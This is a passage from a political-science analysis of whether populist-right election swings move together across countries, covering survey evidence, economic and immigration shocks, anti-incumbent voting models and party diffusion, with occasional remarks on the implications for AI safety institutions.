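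Portugal also suffered badly in the euro crisis, and immigration was not much of a political issue there at the time. Chega, founded in 2019, won a single seat that year, then 7 percent of the vote in 2022 and 18 percent in 2024. In Germany, by contrast, the economy stayed strong, but the arrival of refugees in 2015 led to a bitter political conflict. The AfD just missed the parliamentary threshold in 2013, won 12.6 percent in 2017 and slipped to about 10 percent in 2021 before doubling its share in 2025.

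Breakthroughs aren't always permanent, either. Kenworthy notes that the populist right's share in Denmark rose above 20 percent in the mid-to-late 2010s, then fell below 10 percent while it was growing in much of the rest of Europe. Denmark's Social Democrats had adopted a strict immigration policy, and Kenworthy thinks this may have contributed to the fall.

### Did public opinion move?

The political scientist Larry Bartels has made the best-known case against the idea of a populist wave, in the 2022 chapter and in a book with the same title, *Democracy Erodes from the Top*. He accepts that populist-right parties have gained votes but denies that this reflects a change in what Europeans think.

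The evidence comes from the European Social Survey, which has asked people in many countries the same questions every two years since 2002. The chapter uses answers from 354,829 people up to 2019. Bartels measured attitudes to immigration by combining six questions, such as how many people from poorer countries outside Europe should be allowed in and whether immigration is good for the economy. On a scale from 0 to 10, the European average became 0.42 points more favorable to immigration (standard error 0.17), while political trust fell by 0.05 points (standard error 0.16). With errors this small, a large turn against immigrants or a collapse of trust across Europe as a whole is very unlikely over this period.

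Comparisons between countries are equally hard to reconcile with the view that votes follow opinion. Bartels identified the eight countries where the attitudes that typically go with populist-right voting were most common in 2014–2017. Populist-right parties won at least 10 percent of the vote in only two of them, Hungary and France. These parties did well in Switzerland, Denmark and Norway, which were among the half-dozen countries where such attitudes were rarest.

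Bartels argues that most democracies have always had a "substantial reservoir" of people who might support a challenge to the status quo. How many of them vote for a populist party depends on how good its leaders are, which alternatives voters have, how the electoral system works and whether the mainstream parties have discredited themselves. Press coverage can also help these parties, and Bartels thinks journalists exaggerate the wave. Before Spain's 2023 election, the *New York Times* ran two long front-page stories about the rise of Vox, but it reported the party's poor result briefly on page 8.

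Recent polling fits the reservoir idea in Britain but less clearly in France and Germany. In Pew Research Center's *Right-wing populism in the decade since Brexit* (2026), 32 percent of Britons had a favorable view of Nigel Farage's Reform UK, the same share that liked the UK Independence Party (UKIP) in 2016, when Farage led it. Reform UK now leads British polls, which UKIP never did before a general election, so the same share of sympathizers can yield very different numbers of votes. In France and Germany, however, National Rally and the AfD get significantly better ratings than they did in 2016, though people there may not have changed their minds about immigration.

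Some of Bartels's case depends on presenting growth as an annual rate, which makes it sound slow. In the 2025 essay, Bartels notes that the average share of populist-right parties has grown by less than half a percentage point per year since 2000. Even 0.4 points a year adds up to ten points over 25 years, which would triple the share of a party that started at 5 percent. The pace has also picked up, to about 1.3 points a year over the last decade in the PopuList figures.

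The more serious problem is that the chapter's survey data end in 2019, before the large gains of 2024 and 2025 in Britain, France, Germany, Austria, Portugal and Norway. Attitudes were stable from 2002 to 2019, but they may have changed in the early 2020s, when prices and immigration both rose sharply in much of Europe. Bartels still described attitudes in 2025 as more favorable than at the turn of the century, but they could have been so even after worsening somewhat from a peak.

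In *Who is to blame?* (Social Europe, 2022), the political scientist Sheri Berman accepts most of the findings in Bartels's book but not the lesson that leaders alone are responsible. She argues that politicians can't exploit populist sentiment that doesn't exist, so the citizens who hold it also matter. The review also distinguishes preference, which is what someone thinks about an issue, from salience, which is how much the issue matters to them. Asking the same people whether they like immigration will miss a change in how many of them vote on it.

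### The same views with different priorities

Danieli and colleagues tried to measure that change. They combined survey answers from about 60,000 people in 22 countries with party manifestos, which researchers had coded for 56 policy positions. The data come in three waves, from 2005–2009, 2011–2013 and 2017–2020. In their model, the value V of a party to a voter is

V = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + ζ

where each z is the party's position on one issue, each w is the weight the voter puts on that position, and ζ is the party's general appeal, which covers things like a popular leader. The weights depend on the voter's opinions and circumstances, but the strength of that dependence can change over time. Danieli and colleagues call this strength the voters' priorities. The chance that someone votes for party j is

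P(j) = exp(Vⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Vₖ)

so it rises with the value of that party and falls with the value of the others.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how votes can change when opinions don't. Suppose a voter dislikes immigration and favors a generous welfare state. On a 10-point scale of how well each party matches these views, a populist-right party scores 8 on immigration and 3 on welfare, while the Social Democrats score 3 and 8. If the voter gives immigration a weight of 0.4 and welfare 0.6, the populists' overall score is 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 3 = 5 and the Social Democrats' is 6. With only these two parties, the chance of a populist vote is 27 percent. If the weights are swapped while the voter's opinions and the parties' programs stay the same, the overall scores swap too, and the chance rises to 73 percent.

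To explain the actual rise in populist-right support, Danieli and colleagues replaced the old values in their model with new ones, one component at a time, and calculated how much support changed at each step. Changes in voters' priorities accounted for 45.1 percent of the rise, changes in party positions for 3.0 percent, and changes in voters' opinions and demographic characteristics for 2.9 percent. Voters had come to care less about parties' economic positions, while conservative cultural positions had become more attractive, especially to men, older people, people without a degree and people outside trade unions. Voters with progressive views had also become less inclined to punish parties for conservative cultural positions. A revised version of the paper, Danieli, Gidron and colleagues (2024), reached the same main conclusion.

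This supports Bartels on public opinion. It also leaves plenty of room for his emphasis on leaders and parties, because about 49 percent of the rise is a residual that the three measured components don't explain. Danieli and colleagues found that this residual comes mainly from new parties. The average number of populist-right parties per country roughly doubled between 2005 and 2019, and they estimate that such parties could have won some votes earlier had they existed. The residual would also include votes a party gained by becoming respectable without changing its manifesto.

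The study does disagree with Bartels about differences between countries. Its model predicts that if voters everywhere had the same parties to choose from, the populist right would be stronger in Eastern Europe and weaker in Scandinavia, partly because of voters' opinions there. So opinions may help explain where the populist right is strong, even if they don't explain when it grew.

The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because, when a calculation replaces components one after another, the share of each can depend on the order. Danieli and colleagues also stress that their analysis is descriptive, so it doesn't show why priorities changed, which is the main open question for co-movement. Opinions about immigration change slowly, largely as younger generations replace older ones, but the importance of an issue can jump within months when it dominates the news. If the same event makes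 immigration more important to voters in many countries at once, votes could move together even if opinions don't change. If national politicians raise the issue whenever it suits them, the timing will differ from country to country. Bartels's finding that there is no wave in public opinion is therefore compatible with a wave in votes.

### Elections from 2024 to 2026

This table covers elections to national parliaments and the American presidential election, across twelve countries, between January 2024 and November 2026. It tracks one populist-right party or alliance per country, using the Republicans for the United States, where the populist right has no separate party of any size. It omits vote shares for the two November 2026 elections because official totals are published later.

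| Election | Party | Vote share (%) | Swing | Government afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal, March 2024 | Chega | 7.2 → 18.1 | +10.9 | Center-right minority replaced Socialists |
| France, June–July 2024 | National Rally and allies | 18.7 → 33.2 | +14.5 | Minority of centrists and conservatives |
| United Kingdom, July 2024 | Reform UK | 2.0 → 14.3 | +12.3 | Labour replaced Conservatives |
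| Austria, September 2024 | Freedom Party | 16.2 → 28.8 | +12.6 | Coalition of conservatives, Social Democrats and liberals |
| United States, November 2024 | Republicans (president) | 46.8 → 49.8 | +3.0 | Trump replaced Biden |
| Germany, February 2025 | AfD | 10.4 → 20.8 | +10.4 | Christian Democrats with Social Democrats |
| Canada, April 2025 | People's Party | 4.9 → 0.7 | −4.2 | Liberals stayed |
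| Australia, May 2025 | One Nation | 5.0 → 6.4 | +1.4 | Labor stayed |
| Portugal, May 2025 | Chega | 18.1 → 22.8 | +4.7 | Center-right minority stayed |
| Norway, September 2025 | Progress Party | 11.6 → 23.8 | +12.2 | Labour stayed |
| Netherlands, October 2025 | Party for Freedom | 23.5 → 16.7 | −6.8 | Minority led by the centrist party D66 |
| Sweden, September 2026 | Sweden Democrats | 20.5 → 17.5 | −3.0 | Right-wing government survived |
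| United States, November 2026 | Republicans (Congress) | | | Trump stayed; Democrats won both houses |
| Spain, November 2026 | Vox | | | Right won; new government pending |

The French figures are from the first round. The PopuList results in Morning Star show National Rally rising from 19 to 37 percent, but 37 percent is the second-round share of the party and its allies, after many other candidates had withdrawn. The swing between first rounds is about four points smaller.

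In some countries, the direction of the swing depends on which parties are counted. Canada's small People's Party collapsed, but the Conservatives, who had taken up some populist themes, gained 7.6 points. They still lost to the Liberals, who had benefited from anger at Donald Trump. In Australia, One Nation gained slightly, while the conservative Coalition lost about four points and fell to 32 percent. The Liberal Patriot's *Global Populism Is Rising, Not Waning* calls this a historic landslide defeat. In the Netherlands, the Party for Freedom lost 6.8 points, but two smaller populist-right parties, JA21 and Forum for Democracy, together gained about 7.6 points, so the populist right as a whole gained slightly.

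The populist right gained votes in nine of the twelve elections for which figures are available, but it went on to lead the government only in the United States. In Britain and Norway, it gained more than 12 points, but a center-left party governed afterwards.

### The mixed results of 2026

After gaining in 2024 and 2025, the populist right moved in no clear direction in 2026. Müller (2026), in *Losing momentum*, projects the makeup of the European Parliament from national polls. In April 2026 he found that right-wing populist and far-right parties had stopped gaining in fall 2025, although they would still have won 30 more seats than in the June 2024 European elections.

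That month Hungary voted out Viktor Orbán, who had governed for 16 years and was the best-known leader of the European populist right. Brookings' *Europe's fractured politics and what they reveal about democracy* (2026) calls the vote the most important European election of the year so far. Hungary's figure in the Authoritarian Populism Index fell by 15.9 points to 44.3 percent, which Europaportalen describes as the steepest national drop since 2016. But the winner, Péter Magyar, leads a center-right party, so the populist right's heavy defeat was not a swing to the left.

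Soon afterwards, the far-right Alliance for the Union of Romanians helped the Social Democrats bring down Romania's pro-European government. Eurozine's *The mainstreaming of the European far right* finds a mixed picture overall but a clear trend of conservatives becoming more willing to form coalitions with the far right. If that is correct, the populist right could enter more governments even in years when its vote stagnates.

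In September, populist-right parties had opposite results in Germany and Sweden. The AfD won the state election in Saxony-Anhalt. It had come first in a state once before, in Thuringia in 2024, but the other parties there refused to govern with it. Saxony-Anhalt has only about 2 million people, and the AfD has long been much stronger in eastern Germany than in the west, so the result does not measure the national swing. A week later, the Sweden Democrats lost three points, their first loss in a national parliamentary election.

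In November, Republicans lost both houses of the US Congress, and on the 29th the right won Spain's general election. The results went in opposite ideological directions, but an anti-incumbent swing would explain both, since Republicans held the White House and the Socialists led the Spanish government. Orbán's defeat would also fit that pattern, but the survival of Sweden's government would not.

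### Why a count of wins and losses doesn't measure correlation

Counts of gains and losses don't measure how closely countries move together. This is true of the nine gains against three losses, which look like a wave, and of the mixed results of 2026, which look like the end of one.

A rising trend in each country could produce the table's nine gains in twelve elections without any synchronization. If each country's populist right had a 75 percent chance of gaining at any election, for purely domestic reasons and independently of results elsewhere, twelve elections would produce nine gains on average. Synchronization can also exist without showing up in a count of gains. If every country swung towards the populist right in 2024 and away from it in 2026, their movements would be perfectly synchronized, but gains and losses over the whole period could be equal.

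Sorting the table by year doesn't solve the problem, because each year's average comes from a different set of countries. The average swing was +10.7 points in 2024, +3.0 in 2025 and −3.0 in 2026, and the 2026 figure is Sweden alone. Most countries appear only once in the table, so these averages can't separate a wave that rose and fell from differences between countries. The swings also cover different periods. Portugal's first one covers two years and Britain's nearly five.

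Estimating a correlation requires several swings from each country. Even several swings are of little use when the series are short, as the last three national elections in Austria, Germany and Sweden show.

| Populist-right swings | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria (2017, 2019, 2024) | +5.5 | −9.8 | +12.6 |
| Germany (2017, 2021, 2025) | +7.9 | −2.2 | +10.4 |
| Sweden (2018, 2022, 2026) | +4.6 | +3.0 | −3.0 |

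If we pair the elections in order, the German and Austrian swings correlate at 0.99, but the German and Swedish swings correlate at −0.49. An author could therefore support either side of the argument over whether the populist right moves as one by choosing which country to compare with Germany.

The Austrian figure is probably due to chance. The Freedom Party's loss in 2019 followed a scandal over a secretly filmed video of its leader in Ibiza, and Germany had no similar scandal in 2021. With only three pairs of numbers, unrelated series show a correlation this strong, positive or negative, about one time in twelve. The nine European countries in the breakthrough table form 36 pairs, so around three pairs would show such a correlation even if no two countries' results were related.

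Choosing from a larger pool of elections makes it even easier to find support for either story. The Liberal Patriot's case that populism is rising draws on Japan, Costa Rica, Australia and a single French contest with a 30-point swing. Müller's projection, from about the same time, covers all EU member states and shows a plateau. A fixed list of countries prevents an author from dropping inconvenient ones, but the choice of countries can still bias the result. The twelve countries here, for instance, leave out Hungary, where the populist right suffered its biggest defeat of 2026.

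Someone who used the three-election correlations to choose a second country for a German AI safety institution would pick Sweden over Austria, almost entirely because of noise.

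## Do shared shocks push voters in many countries to the right?

Each country holds too few elections for vote shares alone to show whether populist-right swings are synchronized. But we can estimate how much co-movement a certain kind of shock should produce if we know how many votes it moves and whether it hit many countries at once.

Financial crises, Chinese imports, unexpected inflation and concern about immigration all seem to help the populist right, but their measured effects are small compared with recent swings in the vote. Shared anger at governments has moved more votes, and it pushes voters to the right in some countries and to the left in others.

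### Financial crises

*Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) covers 827 parliamentary elections in 20 rich democracies between 1870 and 2014. It compares the five years after each systemic banking crisis with other years in the same country. Its far-right category starts in 1919 and includes populist-right parties such as UKIP. Since 1950, the far right's vote share has been 3.8 percentage points higher after a crisis than at other times (standard error 1.1), while the far left has gained almost nothing.

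Five years into a postwar recession that came with a financial crisis, the far right's vote share was about 36 percent higher than at the start, so a party with 10 percent of the vote would have had 13.6 percent. In other recessions, it was only about 9 percent higher. Funke and colleagues argue that the depth of the recession doesn't explain the difference, because the far right gained nothing in the first two years of very deep recessions without a banking crisis. By the fifth year, however, the estimated gain in these deep recessions was 29 percent, with a standard error of 25, so their effect may not be so different from that of recessions with a financial crisis.

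They suggest that voters excuse a slump caused by a war or an oil shock but blame a banking crash on policy failures and favoritism, and resent bank bailouts. The study doesn't test these explanations. Kayser's finding that the left loses support in a slump concerns ordinary business cycles, so a recession could hurt the left without helping the far right much.

Some of these crises hit many countries together, as in 2008, while others were regional. After Norway's banking crisis of 1987, the Progress Party rose from 3.7 percent to 13 percent of the vote. In Sweden, the newly founded New Democracy entered parliament in 1991, a year after a crisis began there. Funke and colleagues' main result holds when they leave out the Great Depression and the 2008 crisis. This makes it more believable that banking crises help the far right in general, but the test excludes the two crises that could have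 shifted votes in the most countries at once.

Countries also responded differently to the 2008 crisis. The True Finns rose from 4.1 percent of the vote in 2007 to 19.1 percent in 2011, while the Sweden Democrats gained only about three points. Ireland had one of the worst banking crises, and its main governing party, Fianna Fáil, fell from 42 to 17 percent in 2011. But Ireland had no sizable populist-right party, and voters turned mostly to the established opposition.

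The 3.8-point figure may be too high because the comparison adjusts for permanent differences between countries but not for the far right's general rise over time. Most postwar banking crises happened in the 1980s or later, when the far right was already growing, so it would have done better in the years after a crisis even if crises had no effect.

Federle, Mohr and Schularick (2024), in *Inflation Surprises and Election Outcomes*, subtract each year's average across countries and estimate the effect of a financial crisis at about 1.6 points for the radical left and right combined. That estimate could be too low for a crisis like 2008, because subtracting the average also removes any effect the crisis had on all countries at once.

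The effect doesn't last, either. It peaks around the fifth year, and after the eighth Funke and colleagues can no longer distinguish it from zero. The 2008 crash is therefore a poor direct explanation for the 2024 gains. It may have had a longer indirect effect, since postwar crises added about one party to parliament on average, and the number of parties took a decade to return to normal.

### Imports from China

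Between 1988 and 2007, China's share of manufacturing imports in fifteen Western European countries rose from about 1 percent to about 7 percent. Colantone and Stanig (2017), in *The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism*, studied how this affected 76 national elections. They calculated how exposed each of 198 regions was from the industries that its people worked in at the start of the period:

S = Σⱼ (share of the region's workers in industry j) × (rise in Chinese imports per worker in industry j)

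If Chinese textile imports rise by 1,000 euros for every textile worker in a country, the shock is 200 euros per worker in a region where 20 percent of workers make textiles, and 20 euros per worker in a region where 2 percent do.

A simple comparison of regions could mislead, because a booming economy draws in imports and also makes voters more content. Colantone and Stanig therefore used Chinese exports to the United States to isolate the part of the increase in imports that came from changes in China. They found that a region at the 75th percentile of exposure gave radical-right parties about 0.7 percentage points more of the vote than one at the 25th percentile, at a time when these parties averaged 5 percent. Service and public-sector workers reacted about as strongly as others in the same region, which suggests that people were responding to their area's decline and not only to losing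 their own jobs.

This is good evidence that imports moved votes, but it doesn't show that countries moved together. Colantone and Stanig compare only regions that voted in the same country in the same election, so anything that affected a whole country drops out. Take two invented countries with one exposed and one sheltered region each:

| Radical-right swing | Exposed region | Sheltered region | Difference |
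|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | +5.7 | +5.0 | 0.7 |
| Country B | −4.3 | −5.0 | 0.7 |

The study would find the same effect in both countries, although the radical right surged in one and collapsed in the other. If the regional effect also applies to whole countries, the average shock of 80 euros per worker over two years would have added about one point to the radical right's vote share everywhere. But the regional comparison can't confirm that it does. For example, national parties may respond to trade with new policies that also affect sheltered regions.

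The same imports had a different effect in the United States. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Importing Political Polarization?*, compared congressional districts by how much Chinese competition their local industries faced. Between 2002 and 2010, a district at the 75th percentile of exposure became 11.8 percentage points more likely to elect a Republican than one at the 25th, but its Republican vote share changed by only about −0.5 points, with a standard error of almost 3. Autor and colleagues think Republicans gained votes in competitive districts, where a few points decide the seat, while Democrats gained in districts already safe for either party, though the estimates for each type of district are imprecise.

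The response also depended on an area's racial makeup. Exposed areas became more likely to elect conservative Republicans if they had a white majority and liberal Democrats if they did not. Moderate Democrats lost in both kinds of area. In presidential elections between 2000 and 2016, exposed counties moved toward the Republicans. Autor and colleagues call their evidence for a realignment strong but not definitive.

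The growth in Chinese exports reached all these countries at the same time, but it was slow. It took about two decades in Europe, and in the United States its effect on who won seats appeared only in 2010, after the steepest rise in imports. Such a gradual change can raise support for the populist right across countries over time, but it is less likely to explain why the populist right gained in several of them in the same year.

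### Unexpected inflation

Prices can change much faster. Federle and colleagues studied 365 elections in 18 rich democracies from 1948 to 2023. They define an inflation surprise as

surprise = actual inflation − inflation forecast a year earlier

and add up the surprises between one election and the next, leaving out the election years themselves. When prices rose 10 points more than forecast over this period, the combined vote share of radical parties on the left and right rose by an extra 1.7 points. If real wages had also grown more slowly than usual for the country, the increase was 2.8 points. If wages had kept up, it was 1.3 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. These two estimates are themselves so imprecise that the gap between them could be due to chance.

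The result is also less certain for populists alone. When Federle and colleagues used a different dataset that scores parties by how populist their rhetoric is, the estimate was similar in size, but the standard error was as large as the estimate.

Like the trade studies, this one subtracts each year's average, which removes any movement shared by all places. It shows that radical parties gained more where inflation was more surprising, but not whether inflation raised their support everywhere at once.

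After 2021, prices rose faster than expected in most rich countries at about the same time, so this shock was more synchronized than most. Its size still varied a lot between countries. In 2022, inflation averaged 9.1 percent in Britain but 2.8 percent in Switzerland.

Even where inflation was high, it can explain only part of the swing. Before Germany's 2025 election, Federle estimated in a press release on the science news service idw that surprises in inflation and growth over three years had probably added about 2 percentage points to the combined vote share of the radical left and right. In that election, the AfD gained 10.4 points, and the Left and the new Sahra Wagenknecht Alliance together gained about nine.

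### When immigration dominates the news

Danieli and colleagues attributed 45 percent of the populist right's rise to changes in voters' priorities but did not establish what caused those changes. A sudden increase in the salience of immigration is one possible cause. In fall 2014, 24 percent of respondents to the EU's Eurobarometer survey named immigration as one of the two most important issues facing the EU. A year later, after the refugee arrivals of 2015, 58 percent did.

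This was as close to a simultaneous shock as European politics gets, though some countries were much more exposed than others. Germany, Sweden and Austria took in large numbers of asylum seekers for their size, and Portugal took in very few. Six Western European countries with an established populist-right party held parliamentary elections in 2017, when the issue was still prominent:

| Country | Party | Vote share (%) | Swing |
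|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | AfD | 4.7 → 12.6 | +7.9 |
| Austria | Freedom Party | 20.5 → 26.0 | +5.5 |
| Netherlands | Party for Freedom | 10.1 → 13.1 | +3.0 |
| France | National Front | 13.6 → 13.2 | −0.4 |
| Norway | Progress Party | 16.3 → 15.2 | −1.1 |
| United Kingdom | UKIP | 12.6 → 1.8 | −10.8 |

Three parties gained and three lost. The largest gains were in Germany and Austria, which received more refugees relative to population than any of the other countries except Norway. The losses have plausible national explanations. UKIP had lost its main purpose after the Brexit referendum, the Progress Party was in government, and the French vote came a month after Marine Le Pen lost the presidential election. The refugee arrivals may have helped all six parties, but this shared shock wasn't strong enough to move them in the same direction.

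Salience is also harder to call a cause than Chinese exports or errors in inflation forecasts, because an already growing populist party can get immigration into the news. Votes may therefore drive salience as well as the reverse. The timing in Germany at least fits the view that events came first. The AfD was polling at about 4 percent in the summer of 2015, just after it split, and reached 10 percent within months of the arrivals. The 45 percent figure can't serve as an estimate of the effect because it covers all changes in priorities.

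### How much could these shocks synchronize elections?

To see how these effects compare with the ups and downs of actual elections, suppose that a banking crisis hits every country in one of every four electoral terms and adds 3.8 points to the populist right each time. Over many elections, the variance that this creates is

3.8² × ¼ × ¾ ≈ 2.7

Across twelve national elections between March 2024 and September 2026, the populist right's swings had a standard deviation of about 7.5 points, or a variance of 56. The crises would account for only 5 percent of that variance. If everything else were purely national, two countries' swings would correlate at about 0.05. In calmer times, with a standard deviation of 4 points, the correlation would be about 0.17.

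This assumes that the crisis has the same effect everywhere. But some countries lack a party that can benefit, which lowers the correlation. Other shared shocks would raise it, and several could coincide, as high inflation and high immigration did in the early 2020s. Still, many shocks of this size, or much bigger ones, would be needed to produce the synchronized wave that commentators describe.

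### Voting against whoever governs

Governing parties' losses in 2024 were much larger than any of the effects above. The table shows seven rich democracies that held national elections that year.

| Country | Governing parties | Side | Vote share (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Conservatives | Right | 43.6 → 23.7 | −19.9 |
| Austria | People's Party and Greens | Mostly right | 51.4 → 34.5 | −16.9 |
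| Portugal | Socialists | Left | 41.4 → 28.0 | −13.4 |
| Japan | Liberal Democrats and Komeito | Right | 47.0 → 37.7 | −9.3 |
| France | Macron's alliance | Center | 25.8 → 20.0 | −5.8 |
| Ireland | Fianna Fáil, Fine Gael and Greens | Mostly right | 50.2 → 45.7 | −4.5 |
| United States | Democrats | Left | 51.3 → 48.3 | −3.0 |

The French figures are from the first round of the parliamentary election, the Japanese ones from the party-list vote, and the American ones from the presidential election.

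All seven governments lost votes, as governments typically do, but their losses averaged 10.4 points rather than the usual two or three. The losses fell on governments of the left, right and center, so a swing against incumbents describes the results better than a swing to the right.

In 2024, after the worst inflation in decades, voters in both Britain and the United States turned against the party in office, which helped the left in one country and the right in the other. In July, British voters voted out the Conservatives after 14 years and gave Labour a huge majority of seats. In November, American voters replaced a Democratic president with Donald Trump. Either result on its own could be read as an ideological swing.

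The evidence that inflation caused these losses is weaker than one might expect. *Do Voters Punish Inflation or Pay Cuts?*, a study of American counties between 2021 and 2024, finds that falling real wages predicted Republican gains, while higher inflation itself did not. This is consistent with voters punishing the Democrats for lost purchasing power. But the study compares counties within the same state, so it has the same limitation as the regional studies of trade.

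Federle and colleagues found no clear effect of inflation surprises on incumbents. They estimated that a 10-point surprise raised the opposition's chance of gaining votes by about 1 percentage point, but the standard error was 10 points, so the result is compatible with a large effect or none. Their data also end in 2023, before the losses in the table.

Funke and colleagues report that the government's vote share is 4.4 points lower after postwar financial crises. When power changes hands, they count the new government's votes, so the figure shows that governments after a crisis have a smaller share of the vote, whether or not they were in office when it began. It does not by itself show that voters turned against incumbents.

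### How shared anger can pull countries apart

A simple model shows what anti-incumbent swings do to co-movement. Let R be the swing to the right in a country:

R = −sA + e

A is the anger at governments that all countries share, e is the effect of local causes, and s is +1 where the right governs and −1 where the left does. If A is 6 points and e is zero, the right loses 6 points in a country it governs, such as Britain in 2024, and gains 6 in a country the left governs, such as the United States. In years when voters are unusually satisfied, A is negative and these effects reverse.

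Now let q be the share of the variance in R that comes from A, and assume that q is the same everywhere and that local causes in different countries are unrelated. The correlation between the swings of countries 1 and 2 is then

ρ = s₁s₂q

If shared anger accounts for a share q of the variance, the correlation between two countries is q when the same side governs both and −q when opposite sides do. For example, if q is 0.5, the correlation is 0.5 for two countries with right-wing governments and −0.5 if one has a right-wing government and the other a left-wing one.

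With ten countries, five governed by each side, there are 45 pairs. In 20 of them the two governments are alike, and in 25 they are opposed. The average correlation is

(20 − 25)/45 × q = −q/9

or about −0.06 when q is one half. So voters in all ten countries could be reacting to the same event, and a researcher who averaged the correlations between their left-right swings would find practically nothing. If the right governed eight of the ten, 29 pairs would be alike and 16 opposed, and the average would be 0.14. If it governed all ten, it would be 0.5.

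The same shock can look like an ideological wave in one decade and like noise in another, depending on who was in office when it hit. This may also help explain why the signs in Wallach's data from the 1950s and 1960s fit an anti-incumbent reading and a left-right reading about equally well. Most of the dominant parties were on the right, so the two readings mostly coincide.

If anger is strong enough to remove all ten governments, every s changes sign after the election. Countries whose governments were on the same side still have governments on the same side as each other, though it is now the other side, and countries whose governments were opposed remain opposed. But among the seven countries in the table, the leading governing party went into opposition only in Britain, the United States and Portugal.

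Shared anger at incumbents is therefore most dangerous for AI safety institutions when the countries that host them are all governed by the same side. Britain, then governed by the right, and the United States, then governed by the left, announced the first two such institutions in November 2023. Voters removed both governments in 2024, moving Britain to the left and the United States to the right. If the left had governed both countries, the same anger could have brought the right to power in both within months.

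### Where the populist right has never governed

The model has an important limit, which is that it has only two sides. It treats the right as the government or the opposition, but in many countries the populist right has never governed. Such a party can gain from anger at a left-wing government and at a conservative one. Its own swing, P, is better described by

P = cA + u

where c is a positive number for how much of the anger turns into votes for it, and u stands for local causes. There is no s in this equation. Populist-right swings should therefore be positively correlated across all these countries, even when their left-right swings are not.

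France and Britain are a useful test because they voted within days of each other in 2024. Support for populist-right parties rose sharply in both countries, but the countries moved in opposite directions on the left-right scale. In Britain, Reform UK gained 12.3 points while the governing Conservatives lost 19.9, so the right as a whole fell 7.6 points, from 45.6 to 38.0 percent. Labour gained less than two points. In France, where centrists governed, National Rally and its allies gained 14.5 points in the first round, and the right as a whole gained about seven.

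That is what the two equations predict, if Macron's centrists count as the left in the French contest. This is reasonable when their opponent is National Rally, but not when it is the left-wing alliance, which also gained slightly. Anger at the government can't fully explain the French result, because National Rally's camp gained more than twice as much as Macron's lost. The camp now included some allied conservatives, and turnout had risen from 48 to 67 percent.

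A better test is the European Parliament election of June 2024, when all the member states voted within the same four days. The populist right as a whole gained compared with 2019 in Austria, Belgium, Denmark, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Portugal and Spain, where no populist-right party was then in the national government. France's National Rally gained 8.0 points, Austria's Freedom Party 8.2 and Germany's AfD 4.9. The populist right lost in Finland, Italy and Sweden, where such parties governed or kept the government in power. The Finns Party fell by 6.2 points and the Sweden Democrats by 2.2. Italy's two governing populist-right parties, Brothers of Italy and the League, lost 3.0 points between them, although Brothers of Italy made large gains at the League's expense.

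Three countries are a small sample, and parties in office don't always lose votes. The League gained 28 points in the 2019 European election while in government. Still, the same pattern appeared earlier in Austria, where the Freedom Party won 27 percent in 1999, joined the government and fell to 10 percent in 2002.

If the pattern holds, populist-right parties' results move together most closely while those parties are in opposition nearly everywhere. As they enter government in some countries, the same voter anger will hurt them there and help them where they are still in opposition. This may have happened in 2026, when Orbán and the Republicans lost.

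## Do parties copy and help one another across borders?

The shared shocks researchers have measured are too small to explain most of the populist right's recent swings. Influence between parties is another possible cause, and there is good evidence that it exists. People start new parties after similar ones appear abroad, and established parties seem to adjust their programs a little in response to foreign governments. The populist right also has an international network with conferences, think tanks and powerful American supporters. There is far less evidence that any of this wins votes.

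### How a spatial lag model works

Most statistical studies of copying between parties use spatial lag models. Despite the name, these models can link parties because they share an ideology or because one of them governs, not only because their countries are neighbors.

Böhmelt, Ezrow and colleagues, in *Party Policy Diffusion*, asked whether parties follow foreign governments. They used 215 parties in 26 European democracies between 1977 and 2010, with each party's manifesto placed on a left-right scale from 1 to 10. For each party and year, they added up the earlier positions of all the parties that had recently governed in other countries. This sum is the spatial lag, S, and it goes into a regression:

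y(t) = φ·y(t−1) + ρ·S + controls + ε

Here y(t) is the party's position this year, y(t−1) is its position last year, φ is how much of last year's position carries over, and ε is everything else. Parties move in the same direction as foreign governments if ρ is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative.

Suppose a hypothetical party responds to only three foreign governing parties, whose positions of 4, 5 and 6 sum to 15. If all three move one point to the right, the sum rises to 18. With a ρ of 0.004, the short-run effect is that the party moves 3 × 0.004 = 0.012 points to the right. If φ is 0.75, three quarters of that shift carries over to the next year, when the foreign parties' new positions add another 0.012. Over many years the total approaches the long-run effect of 0.012/(1 − 0.75) = 0.048.

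The model includes a delay because parties take two or three years to write a manifesto. For example, it matches Dutch parties in the 2002 election with the position Britain's Labour Party held in 1997. The average delay is 5.3 years.

Researchers remove common shocks by subtracting each party's average and each year's average, a method called fixed effects. A recession that pushes only southern European parties to the right can still distort the result unless another control captures it.

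### New parties follow their relatives abroad

The best evidence of copying concerns the founding of parties. *Contagion From Abroad* (van de Wardt, Pilet and colleagues, 2023) identified 2,191 parties that contested a national parliamentary election for the first time in 17 Western European countries between 1961 and 2016, including many that hardly anyone voted for. It sorted them into 74 families, from greens and the populist radical right to pirates and satirists. Only 37 of these families ever won a seat. Leaving out the failures would have exaggerated the amount of copying, since successful ideas are the most likely to spread.

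When more parties of a family had appeared abroad about one election earlier, more parties of that family appeared at home. The paper describes the size of this effect in a confusing way. It reports that if a family gained one more new party in each foreign country, of which there were 15 on average, it would gain "1.271" new parties at home. But the outcome in the regression is the natural logarithm of the number of new parties plus one. The coefficient is 0.016, so the effect on the logarithm is 15 × 0.016 = 0.24, and e^0.24 is 1.271. That is a factor by which to multiply the count plus one. For a country that would otherwise have had no new party of the family, the result is

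(0 + 1) × 1.271 − 1 = 0.271

or about a quarter of a party. Put differently, if a new pirate party appeared in each of fifteen countries, a sixteenth would have roughly a one in four chance of getting one because of them.

A common shock could still produce this pattern, so van de Wardt and colleagues ran a placebo test. If founders copy their ideological relatives, parties that are less closely related should matter less. The researchers merged the 74 families into 26 broader ones, for instance combining the populist radical right, neoliberal populists and the extreme right into a single "radical right". The broader families seemed to have an effect, but it disappeared once the model also included the original 74. When they used only four very broad blocs, or grouped all foreign parties together, the effect became negative.

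This makes a general wave of discontent an unlikely explanation, because such a wave should have produced new parties of many kinds. Narrower shocks remain a possible explanation. The spread of file sharing could have produced pirate parties in ten countries even if none of their founders had heard of the others. A surge of refugees could likewise help the populist radical right without doing much for ideologically close neo-fascist parties.

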